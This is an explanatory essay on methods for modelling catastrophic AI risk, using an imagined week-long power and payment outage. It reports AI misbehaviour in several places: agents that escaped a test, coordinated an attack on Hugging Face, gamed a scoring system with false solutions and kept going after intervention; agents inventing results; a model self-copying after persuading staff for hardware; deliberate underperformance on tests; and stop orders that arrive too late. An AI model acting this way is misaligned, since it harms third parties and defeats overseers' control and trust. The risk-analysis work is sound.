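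A rougher outline is often enough to start with. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reduces each danger to a hazard, an event and a consequence before mapping the steps between them. In the outage, the hazard is a model that can break into computer networks, the event is the loss of control over electricity and payment systems, and the consequence is a week of deaths and lost trade. The outline omits the steps between the model and the substations, and the panel's AI researchers and grid engineers will probably disagree mostly about those steps.

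### The outage as a fault tree

To draw a fault tree, analysts write the harm at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause. Unlike a fishbone diagram, the tree also records whether causes have to occur together. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, while under an AND gate all of them have to occur. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) identifies the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick were answering, as the first large-scale use of the method on a complex engineered system.

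For the outage, the harm *H* is that the country goes without power and card payments for over a week. The tree has four events below it:

- *A*: AI agents leave a company's test environment and attack outside systems.
- *B*: Criminals attack with the help of a downloadable model.
- *C*: The attack reaches the control systems of critical electricity and payment operators.
- *D*: Recovery takes over a week.

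The harm needs one of the two attacks, and it also needs both of the later events:

*H* = (*A* or *B*) and *C* and *D*

Multiplying out the bracket, as in ordinary algebra, gives

*H* = (*A* and *C* and *D*) or (*B* and *C* and *D*)

In engineering, a cut set is any set of events that is enough to cause the harm. It is minimal if removing any one of its events would prevent the harm. The set {*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*} is a cut set but not a minimal one, because the outage would still happen without the agents, or without the criminals. The minimal cut sets are {*A*, *C*, *D*} and {*B*, *C*, *D*}.

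To prevent the outage, planners have to break both sets. Better test environments would prevent *A*, but the criminals could still cause the blackout. *C* and *D* belong to both sets, so a safeguard that reliably prevents either one covers both versions of the attack:

not *H* = (not *C*) or (not *D*) or (not *A* and not *B*)

This is useful to the minister, who has little influence over a foreign company's tests and even less over what criminals download. The ministry can pay for stronger separation between office networks and control equipment, which affects *C*, or for restart practice and payment cards that work offline, which affect *D*.

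One safeguard at *C* covers both versions only if both attacks pass through the same point. If the agents arrive through a supplier's software and the criminals use an employee's stolen password, stricter logins would stop only the criminals. The analysts should split *C* into two events and follow each route until the two meet, perhaps at the connection between the office network and the control network. They should check *D* just as carefully, because a restart plan that works once criminals have left might fail while agents are still running.

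The tree also records only whether the harm occurs, not how much. A country that restores power and payments after six days has prevented *H* as the analysts defined it, but has still suffered most of the damage. The analysts can draw a second tree for a two-day outage to see whether a proposed safeguard would also help prevent that.

### An early fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to superintelligence. In their tree, an AI that can improve itself becomes superintelligent, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. An AND gate joins six conditions:

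- It is possible for self-improvement to produce superintelligence.
- People build an AI system that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

In the tree, preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because many quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They added branches labelled "other" in several places for routes nobody had described.

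Barrett and Baum's most useful idea was a gate labelled "AND/OR?", which marked places where they did not know how causes combine. One such gate covered safety measures that developers build in before self-improvement starts and others they apply while it is under way. If either kind would be enough to keep the AI's goals safe, the attempt fails only if both fail, and the gate is an AND. If developers need both kinds, one failure is enough and the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum suggested working through each combination. The outage panel could do the same if its members disagreed about whether a bank needs both electricity and a working telephone network to approve card payments.

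Writing the logic down also exposes mistakes that a reader could easily miss in a story. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence. In the next sentence they require both, since the AI has to become superintelligent *and* escape containment. The difference matters because a single failure defeats the whole defence under an OR gate but leaves the second barrier protecting people under an AND gate.

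The model reflects the literature of its time. One of its two main routes to a self-improving AI is to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, which has little to do with how companies build frontier models today. It also leaves out catastrophes from less capable systems, such as both versions of the outage.

### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs forward from one starting event. Analysts ask in order whether each safeguard works, and draw a branch for each answer. For the outage, they could start with an intruder in an electricity company's office network. Does the company notice and remove the intruder? If not, does the separation between the office network and the control network hold? If that fails too, do engineers restart the grid within two days? The tree has four endings, because a yes to either of the first two questions makes the later ones unnecessary. Only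 the ending where all three safeguards fail is a long blackout.

Event trees suit AI incidents with a clear beginning, such as the release of a model or an escape from a test. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that starts with the release of a model good at phishing. Its branches depend on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. One possible ending is a widespread failure of the power grid. The sketch illustrates the method but omits recovery, which determines whether the outage lasts an hour or a week. Engineers often draw a fault tree for each safeguard in an event tree to find out why that safeguard might fail.

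A bow-tie diagram places an undesired event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts then add preventive controls between the causes and the event, and damage-limiting controls between the event and its consequences. Koessler and Schuett use the example of a model that copies itself during or just after training. One cause is that the model persuades someone to give it access to extra hardware, and a preventive control is to require several people to approve access. One consequence is that nobody knows whether they have found every copy, so the right side needs automated searches for copies and a response plan.

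A company board or an auditor can quickly understand such a diagram and spot a missing control. Koessler and Schuett warn that it assumes a simple chain of causes and ignores how the controls affect one another. A bow-tie of the outage might list the electricity company's security team twice, on the left for keeping intruders out and on the right for checking equipment before the restart. The diagram would not show that the same 12 people cannot do both jobs at once if a second attack begins during the recovery. A detailed diagram can also be an information hazard (true information that could cause harm if spread), because an attacker could use it to learn which controls matter most.

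### Looking for unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on how people and machines control a system, whereas the methods described so far focus mostly on finding something that fails. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows the people and machines in control, the instructions they give and the feedback they receive. Finally, they list the instructions that could be unsafe and look for reasons why a person or machine might give one of them or fail to give a necessary instruction.

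An instruction can be unsafe in four ways. The table gives invented examples of each, using a grid control room's order to reconnect a region after the blackout.

| How the instruction is unsafe | Example from the outage |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The control room waits for proof that the intruders have gone, but no one has agreed what would count as proof |
| Giving it causes danger | The control room reconnects the region while intruders can still operate the equipment |
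| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Homes come back before enough power stations are running to supply them |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Engineers halt halfway after a false alarm and leave the partial grid unstable |

No equipment has to break in any of these cases. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, stress that an AI system can also contribute to a disaster while working exactly as its developers trained it. (Lead author Steve Barrett is not the Anthony Barrett of the superintelligence tree.) The paper's framework covers a simple arrangement with one controller, leaving systems with several AI agents and self-improving systems to later work.

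Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA to study an AI agent that writes software inside a frontier company. Their model of a generic company, built from public documents, has three controllers (an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself), and the process they control is the company's code. One of the unsafe actions was ordering the agent to stop too late, when it had already produced something harmful. This could happen because the oversight team sees the problem at once but has to wait for approval, or because the warning sits in a queue before it reaches the team.

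The off switch works in both cases, and no test of the model's abilities would reveal the delay. The public documents included a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which Carlucci and colleagues compared with how fast an agent can act. Using a related method for analysing early plans, they found that the documents named someone who could expand a system's use, but no person or team for four important control actions, including the authority to pause or restrict a system. The companies may have filled these roles without announcing it, but an outsider cannot check.

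Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA over fault trees, event trees and bow-ties because they thought those methods attribute accidents to failed parts and need a clear triggering event. This objection is strong for slow dangers, such as the grid operator's gradual loss of restart engineers. It is weaker for the outage, because an analyst can add "the stop order arrives too late" to a fault tree like any other event. But the analyst has to think of that event first, and STPA is better at prompting them to do so.

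It is also unclear whether STPA finds more causes than older methods. Its inventors claim it does, but Koessler and Schuett report the view that it may find different causes rather than more of them. They advise companies to begin with bow-ties and keep STPA for complicated problems, because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply. Its results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents could draw a different control structure. They did not rank the dangers they found or confirm that any of them occurs in practice. For the outage, it seems sensible to use the fault tree for the whole scenario and apply STPA to stopping the agents and restarting the grid, the two decisions where delay matters most.

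### Nuclear methods adapted to AI

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and switches, study how often each fails, and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can divide a modern neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, for example by meeting its stated goal in an unexpected way. They compare assessing an AI system's risks to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

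Their framework therefore starts with aspects of an AI system instead of its parts. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors trace pathways forward from these aspects to harms in society, and backward from those harms. For each pathway, they record the evidence and assumptions and place its severity and likelihood in broad bands. They enter the results in a workbook that produces a report card.

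For the outage, one analyst could work forward from "can continue a task for days" and "can reach the internet", while another works backward from "banks cannot approve card payments". If the forward path stops at a company's office network and the backward path stops at the grid's control equipment, the panel has found a missing link and knows which specialists to ask about it, even without estimating any likelihoods.

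Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, so their endorsement is not independent. Carlucci and colleagues are much more sceptical about estimating loss of control step by step. They argue that analysts have no agreed way to divide it into measurable steps, no past catastrophes to count, and no mature tests of what AI systems are inclined to do. The two groups disagree mainly about whether broad bands reflect this uncertainty well enough or still imply more knowledge than anyone has. They agree that analysts should first write out the pathway and its assumptions.

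### What supports the links

The bound for the outage requires a past incident, a test or an engineering analysis to support every causal step. The panel's judges have to decide which steps each piece of evidence supports, since a result that supports one step may be irrelevant to the next.

**Criminals with a downloadable model (*B*).** Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company retrained them for harmful work in biology and hacking to see how dangerous they could become. Even the retrained version did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. This was reasonable evidence that gpt-oss would not give criminals much new help. It cannot rule out *B* today, because the study covered only OpenAI's models and other developers have since released much stronger ones.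 A current test should also use an altered model, because criminals will not leave the safeguards in place.

**From a capable model to a successful person.** The scenario assumes that the model makes up for the criminals' modest skill. The best experiment on this kind of uplift comes from biology. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a series of tasks relevant to working with viruses. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group.

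The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people perform worse. Only about nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and a further analysis estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6). The result is good evidence that models with high scores on written biology tests did not make novices competent in the laboratory in mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about newer models. It bears only indirectly on the outage, because a novice in a laboratory has to do the work by hand, whereas an agent on a computer can carry out many of the steps itself.

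**Reaching the control systems (*C*).** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses simulated networks to measure how far an AI system can take an attack without help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May the institute reported that a later version had also completed an attack on simulated industrial control equipment in some attempts.

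These results make it hard to argue that *C* is beyond the ability of every AI system. They don't establish that an attack on a real electricity company would succeed, because the ranges had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests also used a closed model, so they support the criminal version only if downloadable models catch up, which Stephen Casper thought might take about six months. A better test of *C* would have a model attack a copy of one operator's network while the operator's own staff defended it.

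The scenario requires **a recovery of over a week (*D*)**, but power returned much sooner in the closest precedents. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine, and the companies restored supply within hours, partly by sending staff to operate equipment by hand. In April 2025 a fault with no known link to an attack blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal, and most customers had power again by the next morning. An outage of over a week would need a further cause, such as engineers no longer trusting their control systems or an attacker returning during the restart.

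The grid operator's estimate that a cautious restart would take five extra days is an engineering analysis, so *D* can stay within the bound, but the judges should mark it as disputed. Because *D* is in both minimal cut sets, a mistake about it would undermine both versions of the outage. A timed restart exercise would therefore improve the assessment more than another test of what models can do.

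### The Hugging Face incident as a check on *A*

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. The table compares the steps of the accidental version of the outage with the events in Shivam's summary of both reports, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

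| Step in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents get out of the test environment | Yes. They reached the internet and then an outside company's systems |
| Agents work together | Yes. About 1,200 communicated and about 700 took part in the attack |
| Agents continue after the company intervenes | Yes. OpenAI rebuilt a compromised internal service in early July, and agents were in contact again on 8 July |
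| Agents attack electricity or payment operators | No. They attacked Hugging Face |
| Essential services stay down for over a week | No |

*A* has therefore happened at least once, and the panel can mark it as supported. The incident also gives some support to the assumption that nobody notices an intrusion in time. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents moved through several systems over two months before anyone realised what they were doing. But OpenAI failed to notice its own agents, and an electricity company watching for outsiders might do better or worse. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards for the test, so agents in ordinary use may behave differently.

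The connection from *A* to *C* is much weaker. The agents were originally trying to cheat on the test. Many believed their tasks were impossible and tried to get the automatic scoring system to accept false solutions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as part of the agents' research into that scoring system. So agents will attack a third party when this seems to help with their task, which is the mechanism the scenario needs. But attacking an electricity company would rarely help an agent pass a software test, so the scenario also needs a reason for one to be harmed, such as a task that involves grid software or damage that spreads from another target. Without such a reason, this version fails at *C*, even though its first step has come true.

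METR's evidence also has limits. The investigators could not read tens of thousands of messages by hand in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found no case of it lying to them, but Mother Jones quotes their admission that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". According to The Indian Express, METR's chief scientist said that the AI analysis often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to the week of the attack. The reports are therefore stronger evidence of which systems the agents reached than of why they acted.

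The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, the agents only invented results rather than escaping. METR now wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. It wants them to find out, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which the outage panel also needs to know to assess the link to *C*.

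Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. Her view deserves attention because she studied the case closely, but a fault tree cannot produce such a figure. One of the three events in {*A*, *C*, *D*} has occurred, but this does not put the country a third of the way to a blackout, because the other two could be easy to bring about after the first, or nearly impossible.

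### Failures the diagram leaves out

Two safeguards can look independent in a tree when one event would disable both. Suppose card payments stop only if the main and backup data centres both fail. The main centre fails if it has a fault of its own (*M*) or its substation goes down (*S*), and the backup fails if it has its own fault (*K*) or its substation goes down. If both centres use the same substation, then

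(*M* or *S*) and (*K* or *S*) = *S* or (*M* and *K*)

The country loses card payments if the shared substation fails, so {*S*} is a minimal cut set, even though two failures appear necessary. Analysts will find this from the algebra only if they give the substation a single label. If one engineer calls it "supply to main site" and another calls it "supply to backup site", it will appear in the tree as two separate failures.

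Failures by people and AI systems can also have less obvious common causes. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, one set of policies shaped how engineers used the agent, what the agent could do, how reviewers checked its code and how the monitoring system raised alarms. Pressure to work faster could gradually weaken all four at once. The agents' attempts were similarly linked in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI meant its test runs to be separate, but once the agents could exchange messages, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Treating their attempts as independent would have badly understated the danger.

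Trees also have no natural way to represent loops. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which reviewers judge an agent's new code partly against code it wrote earlier. If the agent has a consistent bias, the standard slowly shifts to match it. In the outage, engineers restart part of the grid, surviving agents shut it down, and the engineers become more cautious, which gives the agents more time. Analysts can handle a short loop by drawing a separate tree for each day. A longer one, such as a run on cash machines, needs a simulation or at least a panel member who keeps asking what people do next.

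Leaving a failure off the tree entirely is the most serious omission. Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear methods assume analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is a poor fit for systems that people use for almost anything. An "other" branch can't be tested, so it is more useful to try to place the steps of each new incident on the existing tree. If a step doesn't fit, the analysts should add it and recalculate the minimal cut sets. For example, a tree that the panel drew in early 2026 might well have had no place for hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

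Tests can make harm look easier or harder to cause than it really is, so the judges should note the likely direction of error beside each result. A range without defenders probably makes an attack look too easy. A small computing budget, or a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, can make it look too hard. The biology trial may understate what novices can do with newer models. For *C*, the evidence contains errors in both directions, and there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

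## Estimating likelihood, or declining to

The fault tree shows which events would have to combine to cause the outage, but not how likely any of them is. A finance minister weighing the outage against floods and pandemics will want to know how likely it is. The panel can count past cases for a few of the events, but has to rely on judgement for the rest. Its answer may be a number, a range, a broad band, or an admission that it has no basis for any of these.

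### Asking experts for numbers

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a common procedure for collecting such judgements. Experts research a question and answer it alone, discuss one another's answers, and then answer again in private. The organiser combines only the second answers. For each quantity, experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes.

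The protocol has experts state how confident they are in their ranges, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow and disagree about what "plausible" means. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) explains how to convert everyone's range to the same level of confidence. Suppose a grid engineer puts the chance of a recovery lasting over a week at 20 per cent, with a range of 10 to 40, and is 60 per cent confident in the range. To convert this to 90 per cent confidence, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60. The range becomes 5 to 50 per cent, which shows the engineer's uncertainty more clearly.

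A simple average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes a way to weight experts by their performance on test questions from their own field, whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, each expert gives a low value that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert can expect about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

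Suppose instead that six true answers fall below an expert's low values and six above the high ones. A well-calibrated expert would perform this badly about once in 700,000 attempts, and that probability is the expert's calibration score. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so experts can't get a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

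Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies, using most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the studies, on a score that combines accuracy and informativeness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, although equal weights did slightly better on calibration alone.

The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. The organiser can ask grid engineers how long past blackouts lasted, and security experts how long past intruders stayed hidden, but there is no comparable set of past attacks on power companies by AI agents. In the forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had no significant correlation with their views on long-run dangers, so people who score well on near-term AI questions may not be the best judges of catastrophic risk.

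### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made the most detailed attempt so far to put numbers on AI-assisted attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method in six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent the whole area of risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
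3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that show what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as AI systems solved harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of losses.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. For each kind, they estimated

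expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An AI system could raise all four factors. Because the factors are multiplied together, moderate increases in each can greatly increase the loss. If each one doubled, the loss would be sixteen times as large. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step.

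Two of the nine models resemble the outage scenario. In both, attackers enter an infrastructure operator's office network and cross to its control equipment. But both assume attackers at the fourth of five levels of ability, while the criminals in the outage scenario have modest skill and rely on a downloaded AI model to make up for it.

In step 5, the experts are told the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical AI system can solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. They then estimate how likely a group with full access to that system would be to succeed at the step being assessed. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and analysts fill in the values between them. When a new model comes out, the analysts can read off an estimate from its benchmark score without reconvening the experts.

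Analysts then turn each answer into a probability distribution. For a chance of success they use a Beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*, with a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the outage example, a Beta distribution with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 would express a belief that the chance of a slow recovery is about 20 per cent but could well be anywhere from 4 to 43 per cent. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value at random from every distribution, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is. SaferAI runs the simulation separately for each expert and pools the draws, so two experts who disagree sharply produce a curve with two humps, which an average would hide.

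In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk. The estimated risk was much higher for a future AI system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. AI helped attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

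These findings are useful mainly for showing where to look. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models. For the rest, the team used language models in place of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language models gave probabilities close to the humans' but often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates expressed more certainty. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems, a problem that could become serious if future systems recognise what the estimates are for.

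The study also measures harm only in dollars, so a minister who wants to estimate deaths would need another model. Its "current" AI systems date from 2025. Models have since completed whole attacks on simulated networks, so the study's estimates for an AI system that solves every task are probably the better guide to 2026.

SaferAI did test one safeguard, having a reviewer check the probabilities. Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer 12 probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and writing false reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data. A reviewer of loss-of-control estimates would have much less to compare them with.

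### Numbers for the outage

The outage occurs if either attack happens (*A* or *B*), the attack reaches the control systems (*C*), and recovery takes over a week (*D*). Since agents have already left a test environment and attacked an outside company, the panel has to narrow *A* before estimating it. Here *A* means that escaped agents attack electricity or payment operators in this country within five years, and *B* means that criminals with a downloadable model do so. All the figures are invented:

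- P(*A*) = 0.05
- P(*B*) = 0.10
- P(*C*) = 0.1, if there is an attack
- P(*D*) = 0.2

If *A* and *B* are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145. If *C* and *D* are independent too, the chance of the outage is

0.145 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0029

or about one in 345. But an attacker good enough to reach the control systems is probably also good at obstructing the engineers who try to recover them. If the chance of a slow recovery is 0.6 once *C* has happened, the result is

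0.145 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0087

or about one in 115. The outage is now three times as likely, although nobody has changed their mind about any single event.

Independence matters much less for the two attacks. If *A* only ever happened alongside *B*, the chance of an attack would be 0.10, and if the two never happened together it would be 0.15. Dependence can change the result far more under an AND gate. The chance that *C* and *D* both happen is 0.02 if they are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 0.1. A panel with little time left should therefore use it to examine how the attack would affect recovery.

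Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models of AI risk treat events as independent, rarely with any justification. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at avoiding detection too. Estimating the link between every pair of events soon becomes impractical, however, because five events form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

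### Bayesian networks

One way to limit the work is to look for a shared cause. In a Bayesian network, analysts draw an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and write a table of probabilities for each variable given its causes. For the outage, they could add the attacker's skill as a cause of both *C* and *D*:

| If there is an attack | Skilled attacker | Other attacker |
|---|---|---|
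| Share of attacks | 10% | 90% |
| Reaches the control systems (*C*) | 70% | 3.3% |
| Recovery takes over a week (*D*) | 80% | 13.3% |

These invented figures give the same overall probabilities as before, 0.1 for *C* and 0.2 for *D*. But most attackers who achieve *C* are skilled, so the chance of *D* after *C* is 0.6. Instead of guessing this figure directly, the panel can argue about something more familiar, such as how many attackers are skilled.

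Analysts can also use a network to update their estimates. If engineers discover an intruder in the control systems, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 10 to 70 per cent, and the control room should prepare for a long recovery. Analysts could enter a new test result or an incident report in the same way.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which has the same lead author as the workshop paper, proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds. AI companies now mostly tie their safety commitments to what a model can do, or to vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift". A network could instead estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack exceeds a stated level of harm, and a high enough chance would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. American aviation rules set a threshold of this kind, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing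 occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the threshold proposal differs from its work mainly in purpose. SaferAI's networks follow the steps of one attack, while the threshold proposal covers the wider system, including defences. It would be more useful to a regulator who needs to know whether a limit has been crossed than to a bank choosing where to spend its security budget. The proposal is still a research plan, and the first networks are expected to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions.

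In a larger network, a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, and analysts seldom have data for more than a few of them. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, such as engineers restarting the grid, agents shutting it down again, and the engineers becoming more cautious. Analysts can repeat the network for each day of the crisis, but then they must estimate many more probabilities.

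### The chance that the model is wrong

Every figure so far depends on the fault tree being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that when an argument implies that a disaster is very unlikely, a flaw in the argument may be much more likely than the disaster. The flaw could be in the underlying theory, in the analysts' model of the situation, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would hardly react.

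The full probability of the outage is therefore

P(*H*) = P(*H* if the model is right) × P(right) + P(*H* if it is wrong) × P(wrong)

Suppose the panel gives its tree a 90 per cent chance of being right, and thinks that if it is wrong the chance of the outage is 0.05. With the first estimate, which assumed independence, this gives

0.9 × 0.0029 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0076

The second term makes up about two-thirds of the total. Using 0.0087 for the first term would raise the total to about 0.013. The panel could spend months refining the tree and barely reduce either figure.

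The 0.05 is not based on a model, which is the weakness of the method. A sceptic could reasonably choose 0.001, and the second term would almost vanish. Writing the calculation down still shows what each side must believe. The expert who puts the outage at one in 5,000 must think that the tree is almost certainly right, or that the outage is unlikely even if the tree is wrong. If the tree has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability of an outage given that error can be no higher than one in 500.

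Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping several models with different structures and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models may give very different figures for the yearly damage but still both show that restart practice would reduce it more than stricter tests of AI agents. For many decisions, that agreement matters more than the figures. The agreement is weaker evidence if the same people built both models, because they may have left the same things out of each.

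### Vivid stories and cautious multiplication

Writing scenarios can distort estimates of their likelihood. The forecasters' mistake about the invasion of Poland is an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. A panel that has spent two days hearing convincing details about the outage could easily make the same mistake.

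In a related effect, people tend to judge a possibility more likely when they estimate its parts separately. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 per cent. A scenario library that lists eight ways to cause a blackout could inflate estimates of a blackout's likelihood in the same way.

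Working through scenarios can also inflate experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to work through scenarios for the future of countries including Canada. The probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100 per cent. The open-minded experts he calls foxes were otherwise the better forecasters, but they showed the strongest effect, apparently because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

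Multiplying many cautious estimates leads to the opposite error. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He put Trump's chance at about 50 per cent for each stage, and so at about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the first stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his estimated chances at the later ones should rise. People also hesitate to give any step a probability close to 1. If six steps each have a true chance of 90 per cent given the earlier ones, the chance of all six is 53 per cent, but an analyst who cautiously estimates 70 per cent for each step gets 12 per cent.

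This is the main dispute over Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The steps run from the feasibility of building powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans to whether the loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the format lowered the estimate. He said one could as easily list everything that has to go right for humanity to keep control, multiply those probabilities, and get a small chance of survival. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to over 10 per cent in 2022.

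Soares's objection shows that the choice of which outcome to divide into steps affects the answer, not that the true figure is high. The panel can check for this effect by having one group estimate the likelihood of the steps that lead to the outage, and another the likelihood of the steps by which the country would avoid it or recover within a week. If the first group gets 1 per cent for the outage and the second gets 80 per cent for avoiding it, the total falls 19 points short of 100, and that gap is a fair measure of how much the choice matters.

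The number of steps matters too. Murray and colleagues usually split an attack's chance of success into many steps, because experts find narrow questions easier and the answers show where a safeguard would help. They admit that this can miss real ways to succeed, since experts who answer five questions about one method can't consider every method they know of, as they could if asked only whether the attackers will get in. Experts may also imagine different methods at different steps, so multiplying their estimates gives the probability of an attack that nobody had in mind.

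### Questions the workshop left open

The 22 workshop participants did not settle how much of the danger a set of scenarios has to cover. Nine cyber models, or eight cells in a library, leave out other ways to cause the same harm. Jackson and colleagues therefore say many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still help a bank choose between two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a risk is below the legal limit, because the missing scenarios might raise it above that limit.

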